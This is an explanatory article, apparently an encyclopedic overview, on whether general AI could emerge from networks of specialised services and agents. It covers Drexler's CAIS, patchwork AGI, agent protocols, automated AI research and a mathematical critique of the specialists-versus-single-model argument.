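# Can general AI arise from specialised systems and tools, and how would developers oversee it?

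## What are specialised, modular and general AI systems?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that can perform any cognitive task that people can routinely perform. Researchers disagree about how it might arise. Some expect it to come from many specialised systems working together, such as theorem provers, code generators, analysis tools and the software that directs them. Others expect it to come from a single model with very broad training, which would use such systems as tools or replace them. How general AI arises would affect how developers could oversee it. They can read the messages that pass between separate parts of a system far more easily than they can interpret the inside of a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. But if they test each part on its own, they may miss an ability that the parts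 have only when combined.

Specialised and general AI systems differ in the range of tasks they can do. A system of either kind is modular if it is built from parts, called modules, that each have their own function and a defined way of exchanging information with the others. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program for olympiad geometry problems, is both specialised and modular. Its language model suggests constructions, and a separate symbolic engine deduces what follows from them (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, 2024).

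### Models, agents and the software around them

A specialised system is an AI system built or trained for one kind of task. A standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Legg and Hutter (2007) observed in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of ability narrow intelligence. It uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. Ordinary chatbots meet this definition, which is much less demanding than that of AGI.

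A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, can translate a letter, write a program or answer a medical exam question, depending on the prompt, which is the text that a user or the surrounding software supplies. On its own, such a model turns an input into an output and keeps nothing from one call to the next.

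A tool call is a model's request to an outside program. The developer gives the model descriptions of the available programs. When the model's output includes a structured request for one of them, ordinary software runs that program and adds the result to the model's input. For example, ChatGPT makes a tool call when it uses a web browser to answer a question about this morning's news.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and tool calls to pursue an assigned task. A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again, until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. In *Building effective agents*, the AI developer Anthropic uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and calls a system a "workflow" if programmers have fixed the steps in code. A workflow might always write an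 outline, check it against set criteria and then write the full document.

The scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools and sets the order of its steps. In the coding agent, the scaffold stores the record of past edits and starts the tests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) defines an agent's configuration at any moment as the model's parameters plus its scaffold, and treats behaviour as the joint result of the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" in much the same way, for the tools and the code that combines them with the model. Anthropic fixed a fault in its coding agent by changing a tool and leaving the model as it was. The agent had made mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder, once it had moved out of the project's main folder. The mistakes stopped when engineers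 made the tool accept only full paths.

A router chooses which specialist receives an input. A customer-service system may send refund requests to one process and technical questions to another, or easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents the router as a function that gives each input a number from 1 to K, the number of specialists. If the number is 3, specialist 3 produces the answer. If the router gives an input the wrong number, the wrong specialist answers it, even if the right one would have answered well.

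An orchestrator divides a task, assigns the pieces to other components and combines their results. For example, if a user requests a change that affects many files of a large program, the orchestrator has to work out from the request which files need editing before it assigns each one to a component. A router instead chooses from a set of destinations that its designer fixed in advance.

A compound system combines several models and tools to produce its results. AlphaCode 2, Google's system for programming contests, generates up to a million candidate programs for one problem, then filters and scores them. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) divides the components into models, which predict or generate; algorithms, which dispatch requests, check outputs and combine results by fixed rules; and tools such as databases. Zaharia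 and colleagues define compound systems broadly. In one of their examples, Google's software called a single model 32 times on each question of a knowledge test and returned the most common answer if enough of the 32 agreed. By that standard, almost every agent is also a compound system.

### A worked example: the financial report

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the division of labour with four agents that together produce a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, has Agent B search for market news and corporate filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends using those figures and the market news. Agent A then writes the summary from the other agents' results.

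Each agent works only with what it receives. If B misses a filing, C cannot extract its figures, and D may calculate correctly from an incomplete set.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind conclude that the team can do financial analysis, although none of its members can do it alone. This depends on how the designer divided the tools. B cannot calculate trends because the designer didn't give it a way to run code, and a single agent with a search tool, a document reader and a code interpreter could attempt every step. The example is a thought experiment and doesn't show which arrangement would write the better report. Tomašev and colleagues use it to introduce patchwork AGI, meaning general capability that first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They name Eric Drexler's 2019 account of AI as a collection of bounded services as a precedent.

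### Where modularity can lie

The boundaries between modules can run inside one neural network, between the components of one product, or between systems with different owners.

The usual modular design inside a network is the mixture of experts. The network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating component that sends each fragment of text to a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) treats the design as part of a language model's architecture and covers a gating method that makes the routing trainable. Training therefore determines what each expert does. No one assigns one expert to law and another to chemistry, and what an expert learns to handle may not match any subject a person would name.

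In a product, people choose the components. ChatGPT Plus, as Zaharia and colleagues described it in 2024, joined a language model to a web browser, a code interpreter and the image generator DALL-E, and the model determined when to call each one. Using separate components changes how developers can improve the system. They can train a single network end to end, which means training the whole network on its final result without specifying what each part does. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the final error, then adjusts all the parameters together. It cannot carry that calculation through a search engine or a code interpreter. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) reviews substitutes for this method. One uses a second language model to suggest in words how to revise a component's prompt.

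Modules in independently owned systems need a shared standard to communicate. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents from different companies find one another and pass on tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and address in a standard format. Another agent can look up the card and hand over work without a person arranging it. A related standard, the Model Context Protocol, connects agents to tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), reported that Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside apps. Tencent is among the first large app makers to connect, so that an assistant can start messages and calls in WeChat. The foundation hosts the standard and has an interest in its success, but these examples are named products from separate companies.

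A system can be modular at one of these levels and opaque at another. The A2A Project describes its protocol as a link between "opaque agentic applications". This opacity is deliberate. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists it as a benefit because agents can collaborate without revealing their memory, internal logic or tools, and their owners can keep data and trade secrets private.

The financial report shows how the levels fit inside one another. Suppose one company built all four agents. Its engineers can keep a trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and outputs from one run, and find in it the exact revenue figure that C sent to D. They cannot learn from the trace why C's model took that figure from a table with several candidates, because the selection happened inside a neural network. If B instead belongs to a news vendor and the company reaches it through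 A2A, the engineers still have B's reply but may have no record of its searches or of the articles it left out. D's model may also be a mixture of experts whose internal routing nobody has examined.

### Early systems built from parts

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored a human specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. MYCIN, at Stanford University, used several hundred of them to recommend antibiotics for bacterial infections. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, split its work among separate "knowledge sources" for sounds, words and phrases. Each source could add or revise hypotheses in a shared data structure, the blackboard, and a scheduler chose which source ran next. Marvin Minsky applied a similar idea to the human mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986), where intelligence comes from many simple agents that are not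 intelligent on their own. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) connects this view with a period when AI researchers judged machines task by task and textbooks often left out learning. The revival of machine learning in the 1980s brought back the opposite view, that the mind is a general learner that starts almost blank. Chollet thinks both views are probably wrong about people.

### Three definitions of general intelligence

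Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a general-purpose system capable of performing any task that humans can routinely perform. A system with any number of parts can qualify if it can complete the whole range of these tasks, which they say calls for perception, memory, reasoning, creativity and much else. A system that writes sound financial reports has shown that it can do one of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets a slightly lower bar of human-level performance on "most cognitive work", which it says includes most economically valuable remote work.

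For Legg and Hutter, intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn this into a formula. An agent π and an environment μ take turns: the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

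Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within that limit. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much.

Deep Blue gets a very low score. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is just one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and the machine earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. 90% of the time, this learner takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess badly, but it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. The formula places no limits on an agent's inner workings, so the four-agent team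 would count as one agent if it took in observations and returned actions as a unit. Nobody can compute any agent's exact score, because K is not computable and researchers can only approximate it.

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and the difficulty of generalising to new situations. If two systems with similar priors get the same amount of practice at tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. On this view, a procedure that trains networks to play games may have some intelligence, but the finished network for one game is only a "skill program", a fixed product of the learning. Chollet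 likewise treats a chess program as evidence of its programmers' intelligence.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of grid puzzles that assume only near-innate knowledge of objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and basic geometry. The definition would give the financial-report team little credit for a good report, but would give it credit for learning an unfamiliar kind of analysis, such as an insurance audit, from a handful of examples. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that a definition based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass it trivially, while one based on skill acquisition can be so narrow that its benchmark measures aptitude for a single class of puzzle.

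## How could many narrow services add up to general intelligence?

The four agents that write a financial report can do only the kinds of work their designer equipped them for. A larger team could do more, but any fixed list of specialists leaves some task out. Two proposals explain how specialised systems could together come to do everything that people can. In Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), some services build new ones whenever the existing ones fall short. In the patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues, agents with different owners find one another and combine their skills, possibly without anyone planning the result.

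### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from what AI systems do for their users. He argued against a picture of advanced AI that was common at the time, in which a single agent with its own goals rewrites its program until it surpasses people at everything. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service more tightly as the delivery of a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time.

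Drexler's main example is translation. The system takes in text, produces a translation, and the job ends. The job is bounded, but the system's knowledge can be very broad. To translate a geophysics paper well, it may need to know a good deal of geophysics. Drexler argues that if developers train the system for both quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only for translating, because any other computation would be waste.

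He also separates the ability to do something from the ability to learn it. He imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories but still solves hard problems brilliantly. AI developers routinely make this separation when they train a model and then release it as fixed software. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, can pool records from its whole fleet, train a better driving system centrally, test it and send it to every car, so the cars improve without rewriting their own software.

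### The service of developing services

Drexler holds that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he treats this ability as another service. Developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the builder need not change. Shah explains that the collection is general because nearly everything people do can count as a task, including creating a new service. When a client brings a task that no existing service covers, the development services train a new model for it or combine existing services, so the collection can acquire the means to do any task even though no single service can do them all.

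Development itself divides into services. Some interpret a client's request, ask for clarification and suggest designs. Others build and test the product, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Drexler adds services that predict whether people would approve of a plan, and services that attack a new product to find its faults. He concludes that such a collection would already be general AI, and that his account differs from the familiar picture of AGI mainly because he doesn't assume general intelligence has to be a single agent.

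Drexler bases his case for many services over one large system on the division of labour. Different people can learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering at the same time, because little in one field depends on the others. A company then coordinates the specialists. Drexler expects the same to hold for machines, and argues that a single opaque system for all these fields would need the same divisions inside it, where nobody could see them.

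One weakness of the comparison with companies is that every specialist in a company is also a person with general intelligence, who can notice that an instruction makes no sense or ask a colleague what a form is for. A company's success therefore doesn't show that narrow parts would add up to a general whole. Drexler's other example is a 2017 translation system with a mixture-of-experts design, in which thousands of experts came to specialise in different aspects of language during training. This is good evidence that dividing labour helps, but engineers trained the experts together inside one network, so it is weak evidence for building services separately.

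### How a new task finds a service

A large collection of services needs a way to send each task to the right one. Drexler proposes a router that uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from something such as a picture, a sentence or a product, and it marks a position in a space with tens to thousands of dimensions. Training places similar things close together. Drexler suggests training embeddings for tasks and services jointly, so that the description of a task lands near the services that perform it well.

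The most common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If q is the embedding of the task and k is the embedding of a service, then

similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

where q · k is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two vectors. Two vectors that point the same way score 1. Two random vectors in a space of many dimensions usually score close to 0, so a score well above 0 marks a neighbour. The search can be fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million embeddings in milliseconds on one processor. The Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

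Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers a region of this space. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles represents tasks that no service yet performs. Two slower backstops lie behind the tiles. In metalearning, a system uses its experience of learning many tasks to learn a new one efficiently. AI research services search through network designs, training algorithms and data sets. These backstops cover more of the space than ordinary services, but the first use of each new product takes extra time, data and computation.

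Suppose the operators of a Mars rover want a warning whenever its camera shows loose sand. A service that interprets requests asks them how fast the warning must arrive and how many false alarms they will tolerate. It then writes a description of the task, which takes images of Martian ground as input, produces a warning as output and needs a model small enough for the rover's slow computer. The router embeds this description and compares it with the existing services. Say it scores 0.7 against a service that labels ground types in desert photographs, 0.4 against one that labels street scenes and almost 0 against a translator. If the collection uses a service directly only when the score is above 0.9, the task falls in a gap between the existing services.

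A metalearning service now copies the desert model, which stays in use unchanged, and trains the copy on a few hundred labelled photographs from Mars. A testing service tries the copy on photographs left out of the training, and another service searches for pictures the copy gets wrong. If the copy fails, the research services take over and might try other network designs or generate artificial images of Martian sand. Once a model passes, the collection stores it with its own embedding, and the next request for a sand warning goes straight to it.

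The method works only if a service's closeness to a task in the space predicts how well it will perform that task. The router could place a task unlike anything in its training near the wrong services. Drexler had evidence that embeddings worked for images, sentences, molecules and shop products, but he proposed matching arbitrary tasks to services as an idea to explore through experiments. He thinks the picture of tiles would remain useful even if another matching method proved better.

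It is also unclear how much ability the development services would need. Drexler expects them to delegate to narrower services. Shah compares the model to a scheme that splits a question into subquestions until a basic system can answer each one. Some hard tasks may not split up that way, and Shah admits that he has no detailed account of how services would perform complex ones. Wei Dai, in a comment on Shah's summary, doubts that narrow methods could predict how disruptive a new technology will be. He adds that if making such predictions needed a general-purpose reasoner, that reasoner could replace many of the narrow services. Shah expects services to arrive first, but he also expects a single agent trained end to end to outperform them at most tasks once someone can build it.

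### The argument from research automation

Drexler expects AI to improve quickly without any self-rewriting agent. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up all human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up all of AI research.

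Faster AI research produces better AI, which automates more of the research. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often imagined it happening inside one machine that improves itself, while Drexler places it in the research process as a whole. Designing a training algorithm, building a benchmark and designing a chip are separate jobs, and none requires competence at everything. One system can find a better training algorithm, which engineers can use to train a different system. By 2017, programs were finding better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define the range of options to search.

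The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is as strong as the first premise, which Drexler introduces as a hypothesis. A great deal depends on the word "all". If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast, the work as a whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Even if AI did 80% of research work instantly, research would be only five times as fast, because people would still do the remaining fifth at the old speed.

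Google has met this limit on a small scale. AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Gemini, made a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini 23% faster. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, this cut the total training time by only about 1%. On those figures, the routine took up about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than that.

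### Has AI sped up AI research?

The share of new Google code that AI generates and people then review rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Agents and developers also completed one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process.

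The formula above shows how the two findings can both be true. If AI did a tenth of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, research would go only about 11% faster. Writing code is only part of research, which also includes choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish.

A month later, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement were behind both faster model development and better performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The Spanish technology site Xataka, covering the same interview in *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, reported that he did not explain how Google applies the method. He also named other causes, and traced much of the improvement to investments the lab had made six or seven months earlier.

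Both accounts could be accurate. AI tools can contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up overall progress, for instance because the remaining research problems are harder. The interview also covered Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released after the October report. But the October finding deserves more weight because Google based it on a structured assessment, while Kavukcuoglu gave no measurements. He was also speaking for a company whose parent, Alphabet, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). The October finding also comes from Google, though, in a report meant to show that the company has its models' risks under control.

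Google's managers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean something close to Drexler's process. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in October that Google was "pretty far from the end state", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He described agents that work alongside researchers on various parts of model development. This fits Drexler's expectation that automation would spread through research task by task, without a system that rewrites itself. His expectation of specialised tools fits less well, because one family of general models does many of the separate jobs. Google's engineers use Gemini, and AlphaEvolve runs on it.

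Researchers disagree about where this leads. Newman, Khan and colleagues write in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 workshop, that some observers expect full automation of AI research and a rapid acceleration, while others regard AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that growth in finite systems usually slows, following an S-shaped curve. They say that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when such limits will take effect.

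### Patchwork AGI

Drexler's collection handles a new task by building a new service, whereas the network that Tomašev and colleagues describe relies mostly on skills its agents already have. An agent that cannot do a task passes it to the agent with the most skill or the best tools. If no single agent is good enough, the agents break the task into smaller ones, restate it or work on it together.

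For narrow services to add up to general intelligence, the agents providing them need complementary skills, but they can share the same underlying model. Two companies might build on one foundation model. One could add a legal database and a fixed procedure for checking contracts, and the other a code interpreter and a procedure for testing software. Each set of additions, or scaffold, improves performance in its own field and may reduce it elsewhere. The companies then have two specialist agents, although neither trained a specialised model.

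Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of models could become general before any single model does, because the skills of individual models are patchy. A model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make a trivial mistake on an easy one. In 2025 they wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that take people three hours. That limit was soon out of date. Genewein and colleagues cite AI runs that rewrote Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, in another programming language in under two weeks. As single agents become more capable, they have less need of a network to fill the gaps in their abilities, and it becomes more likely that one agent will reach general ability first.

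### Why buyers might prefer specialists

The hypothesis also rests on cost. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most advanced general models are too expensive for the great majority of tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This demand supports many specialised agents, and much of the further progress comes from better routers and orchestrators. AGI would then be a property of the whole economy of agents, and people would mainly direct and check the work.

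A made-up example shows when the argument holds. Suppose that a general model costs $1.00 per task and succeeds 98% of the time, while a specialist costs $0.10 and succeeds 95% of the time. Finding the specialist and sending it the task adds $0.02. If a failure costs the buyer L dollars, the expected cost of a task is

general model: 1.00 + 0.02 L

specialist: 0.12 + 0.05 L

The specialist is cheaper as long as a failure costs less than about $29. That might be the case for sorting customer emails, but is very unlikely for a legal filing.

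Falling prices weaken the case for specialists. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. If both models in the example became ten times cheaper and the cost of finding and using the specialist stayed the same, the specialist would be the better choice only if a failure cost less than about $2.30. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may still be slightly cheaper. A slight saving can matter to a firm with millions of similar tasks, but it is little reason to find a new specialist for a job that comes up once.

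The most capable models may also stay expensive. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced systems might need much more computation, especially in competitive fields such as cyber-defence. Buyers would then have a lasting reason to use cheaper models for easy work. But a cheaper model can be a smaller general model, and a network of those would be less of a patchwork of specialists.

### How protocols connect the agents

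Specialised agents can combine their skills only if they can find one another and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of communication standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. They name the two standards already introduced, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). With MCP, a program publishes a list of its tools and the inputs each one needs, and an agent's scaffold can read the list and call the tools. A2A links agents through the cards they publish.

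A shared protocol reduces the number of connections that engineers have to build. If each pair of 100 agents needed its own connection, engineers would have to build and maintain 4,950 connections. With a shared protocol, each agent needs one interface, so they build only 100. Adding another agent then takes one more interface instead of 100 more connections.

Agents that share a common format can still do poor work. An agent card contains the owner's description of what the agent can do, which may be wrong. An orchestrator that chooses agents by their cards alone could send contracts to an agent that reads them badly. The orchestrator would need test results or a record of past performance to choose well.

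Adoption may also be slow for non-technical reasons, such as the need to reorganise work. Tomašev and colleagues compare agents to electricity and information technology. Firms adopting those technologies first spent money on reorganising their work, so measured productivity fell before it rose. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. The network of agents will remain sparse, and general ability will take longer to appear, if replacing human work with agents stays expensive. But if standards bring the cost of connecting agents close to zero, the network could grow faster than the safeguards around it.

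### Gradual or sudden onset

General ability could build up gradually as agents with new skills join the network. Tomašev and colleagues also describe how it could emerge suddenly, without any individual agent having to improve, if someone introduces an orchestrator that is better at dividing tasks and choosing agents, tools and scaffolds.

Simple arithmetic shows why the change could be abrupt. Suppose a task has ten steps and succeeds only if the orchestrator assigns every step to a suitable agent. If the choices are independent, an orchestrator that chooses correctly 80% of the time completes about 11% of such tasks, while one that chooses correctly 95% of the time completes about 60%. Real orchestrators can check results and retry, so the jump may be smaller. Even so, a moderate improvement in one component can greatly increase what the whole network can finish.

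Agents in the network might coordinate without a central orchestrator, either by asking each other for help directly or by buying services in a market. In a market, prices would partly coordinate their work, as they do among people.

People could supply some of the missing abilities. An agent network might hire an electrician to inspect a cable or a specialist to answer a narrow question. Tomašev and colleagues admit that human help could make the idea trivial, since a network that can ask people for any kind of help can do whatever people can do. They would still call the network patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow or physical tasks while the network set the goals and coordinated the work.

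Tomašev and colleagues present patchwork AGI as a hypothesis and report no experiment in which a network reached general ability. Their comparisons with firms and financial markets have the same weakness as Drexler's, because the people in firms and markets already have general intelligence.

### Who designs the whole, and who sets its goals?

Drexler thinks AI development already largely follows the services model, and he wants developers to keep to it because it seems safer and no less efficient. They would design each service for a known purpose and set how it communicates with the others. No single company has to design the entire collection, and Drexler thinks it could grow under either centralised or scattered development.

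He returned to these ideas in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay that describes intelligence as a resource that people can organise. He compares a large AI system to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon without any single person understanding everything. Competing models would propose plans, and people would choose among them with advice from other AI systems. Specialised systems would then carry out bounded tasks with limited authority and resources, and others would check the results.

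In the same essay, Drexler claims that compound systems "have become dominant" and that his framework anticipated this. His footnote quotes a weaker claim from the February 2024 essay by Zaharia and colleagues, that the best results increasingly come from compound systems. Zaharia and colleagues count even a single model sampled 32 times as a compound system, and in that broad sense Drexler is probably right about current products. But a product whose agents are all copies of one general model with different instructions can also meet this definition, so the popularity of compound systems is weak evidence that specialists are replacing general models.

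Each owner in a patchwork designs an agent, without anyone having to design the network. Tomašev and colleagues mention proposals to deliberately build AGI from modules, but they focus on the unplanned case because deliberate builders could at least add safeguards as they went.

The goals also come from different sources. Drexler's services work on tasks that clients set, and he expects senior decision-makers to keep strategic choices for themselves. These choices have high stakes and rarely need a machine's speed, and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. In a patchwork, many owners give their agents separate goals. The combined result may resemble a market outcome that no participant chose, or the network may come to act like a company, with objectives that differ from its members'. Drexler doesn't rule out something similar in a collection of services, and he calls for more research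 on how to avoid emergent agent-like behaviour.

The two routes could also overlap. A company might build a well-tested translation service with a clear purpose, as Drexler recommends, and publish it through A2A. An orchestrator at another firm could combine it with services from fifty other companies. Each service would have a designer and a bounded task, but nobody would have decided what the whole network should be able to do.

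## Does the mathematics favour many specialists over one general model?

Drexler, as well as Tomašev and colleagues, support their proposals by comparison with firms and markets. Liao and colleagues instead use mathematics in their position paper, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They claim that one model trained on every task must compromise between them, and that a router with a set of specialists needs far less data. However, their derivations include information about how the tasks divide for the specialists but not for the single model. Other theorems show that a single network can find and use the same divisions.

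### The average trap

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it performs a task. A network trained on several tasks minimises a weighted average of their losses. Liao and colleagues assume that each task has its own best parameter setting and that the loss rises in every direction away from it. If the best settings differ, no single setting can minimise the loss on every task, a problem they call the average trap.

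Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and two equally important tasks with these losses:

L₁ = ½θ²

L₂ = ½ · 9(θ − 1)²

The first task's loss is lowest at θ = 0, and the second's is lowest at θ = 1 and curves nine times as sharply. The average loss is ¼θ² + (9/4)(θ − 1)². Its slope, ½θ + (9/2)(θ − 1), is zero at θ = 0.9, where the two losses are 0.405 and 0.045 and their average is 0.225. Two specialists, each with its own parameter, would both reach zero loss. The compromise is close to the best setting for the sharply curved task, so most of the loss falls on the other task.

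For K tasks, the penalty is approximately

Σ (αₖ/2) · (θ − θₖ)ᵀ Hₖ (θ − θₖ)

where αₖ is the weight of task k, θₖ is its best setting and Hₖ is a matrix that describes the curvature of its loss. The formula is exact for the example. For other losses it is reliable only if the best settings lie close together, whereas Liao and colleagues expect the trap to matter most when a model has to cover very different tasks.

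### How a large network escapes the compromise

The trap in the example disappears if the model knows which task it faces and has one more parameter. Let z be 0 for the first task and 1 for the second, and replace θ with a + bz. Both losses are zero when a = 0 and b = 1. A real model can often recognise the task from its input, since a contract looks different from a chess position. The router that Liao and colleagues propose has to make the same distinction from the same input.

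The bowl assumption also fails for large networks. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) studies networks with more parameters than the training data has constraints. The exact solutions of such a network usually form a continuous curved surface, so the loss is not bowl-shaped even close to a solution. Adding a task adds constraints, but the network can generally fit all the tasks at once as long as its parameters still outnumber the constraints. When Liao and colleagues analyse how much data each design needs, they assume a network large enough to fit all its training data, which is hard to reconcile with isolated, bowl-shaped minima.

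They reply in an appendix that the conclusion still holds whenever the tasks' gradients conflict, that is, when a training step that helps one task hurts another. Such conflicts can slow training, but they don't prove that the trained network will be a compromise between the tasks.

The penalty can be real when a model is too small for its tasks. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) describes a fixed-size model that learned to rewrite informal text in standard spelling. Its performance reportedly fell about 40% from its peak once it served twelve languages, and about 52% when the researchers also capped the total training data, so more data did not remove the decline. The experiment could not separate the effects of too few parameters, interference between languages and less training on each one.

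A larger model might fix this without separate specialists. *ATLAS* (2025) fits a formula to models trained on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages. One exponent describes how much larger a model must be as languages are added, and another describes whether data in the other languages helps or hurts.

### Why specialists might need less data

The larger claim is about data. Suppose a learner must predict a quantity from D input numbers and knows nothing about how the inputs are arranged, so it can only rely on training examples near the new input. If N examples fill a D-dimensional cube evenly, neighbours are roughly N^(−1/D) apart. If the correct answer changes at a limited rate as the input changes, the error is at most proportional to that distance, so the upper limit on the error also falls as N^(−1/D).

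Real data usually vary in far fewer ways than the number of values used to record each example. A photograph of a teapot on a turntable may have a million pixels, but the turntable's angle determines the whole picture. The possible photographs therefore form a curve in a million-dimensional space. Mathematicians call such a curve, or a surface with more dimensions, a manifold, and its number of dimensions the intrinsic dimension, d.

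Liao and colleagues assume that the inputs for each task lie on a separate manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) provides some support for this with its finding that common image datasets lie on disconnected pieces with different intrinsic dimensions.

In the proposed system, a router recognises the manifold and passes the input to the right specialist. Each of the K specialists trains on N/K examples and works in only d dimensions. Liao and colleagues add up the specialists' errors, so the comparison is

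single learner: N^(−1/D)

K specialists: K · (N/K)^(−1/d)

With D = 20, d = 4 and K = 10, and constant factors left out, the errors are:

| Training examples | Single learner | Each specialist | Sum for ten specialists | Sum relative to single learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.501 | 0.056 | 0.562 | 1.12 |
| 10^9 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.28 |

With a million examples, the specialists do slightly worse than the single learner, and they overtake it at about 1.8 million. However, it is odd to compare the sum of ten specialists' errors with one learner's error. If the tasks are equally common, the error on a typical request is the specialists' average error, so both ratios should be divided by ten, giving 0.11 and 0.03.

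Two details of the derivation affect such figures. Liao and colleagues later shorten (N/K)^(−1/d) to N^(−1/d), which drops a factor of K^(1/d). The shortened formula gives a ratio of 0.63 at a million examples, which wrongly favours the specialists. The theorem they cite for the single learner has a slower rate, N^(−1/(2+D)), because it allows for noise in the data. If 2 is added to the dimension for both the specialists and the single learner, the summed ratios become 2.75 and 1.19, and the specialists do better only after about four billion examples.

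Both errors are power laws in N, so their ratio is too, although Liao and colleagues call the specialists' advantage exponential. In the example, ten times as much data improves the specialists' relative position by a factor of about 1.6. The amount of data needed does grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. To halve its error, a learner in d dimensions needs 2^d times as many examples, which is 16 times as many in four dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty.

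### One network can find the structure

The twenty-dimensional rate applies to a learner that treats its inputs as if they filled the whole space. In this argument, the inputs lie on low-dimensional manifolds whichever system receives them. The question is whether a single network can use that low-dimensional structure.

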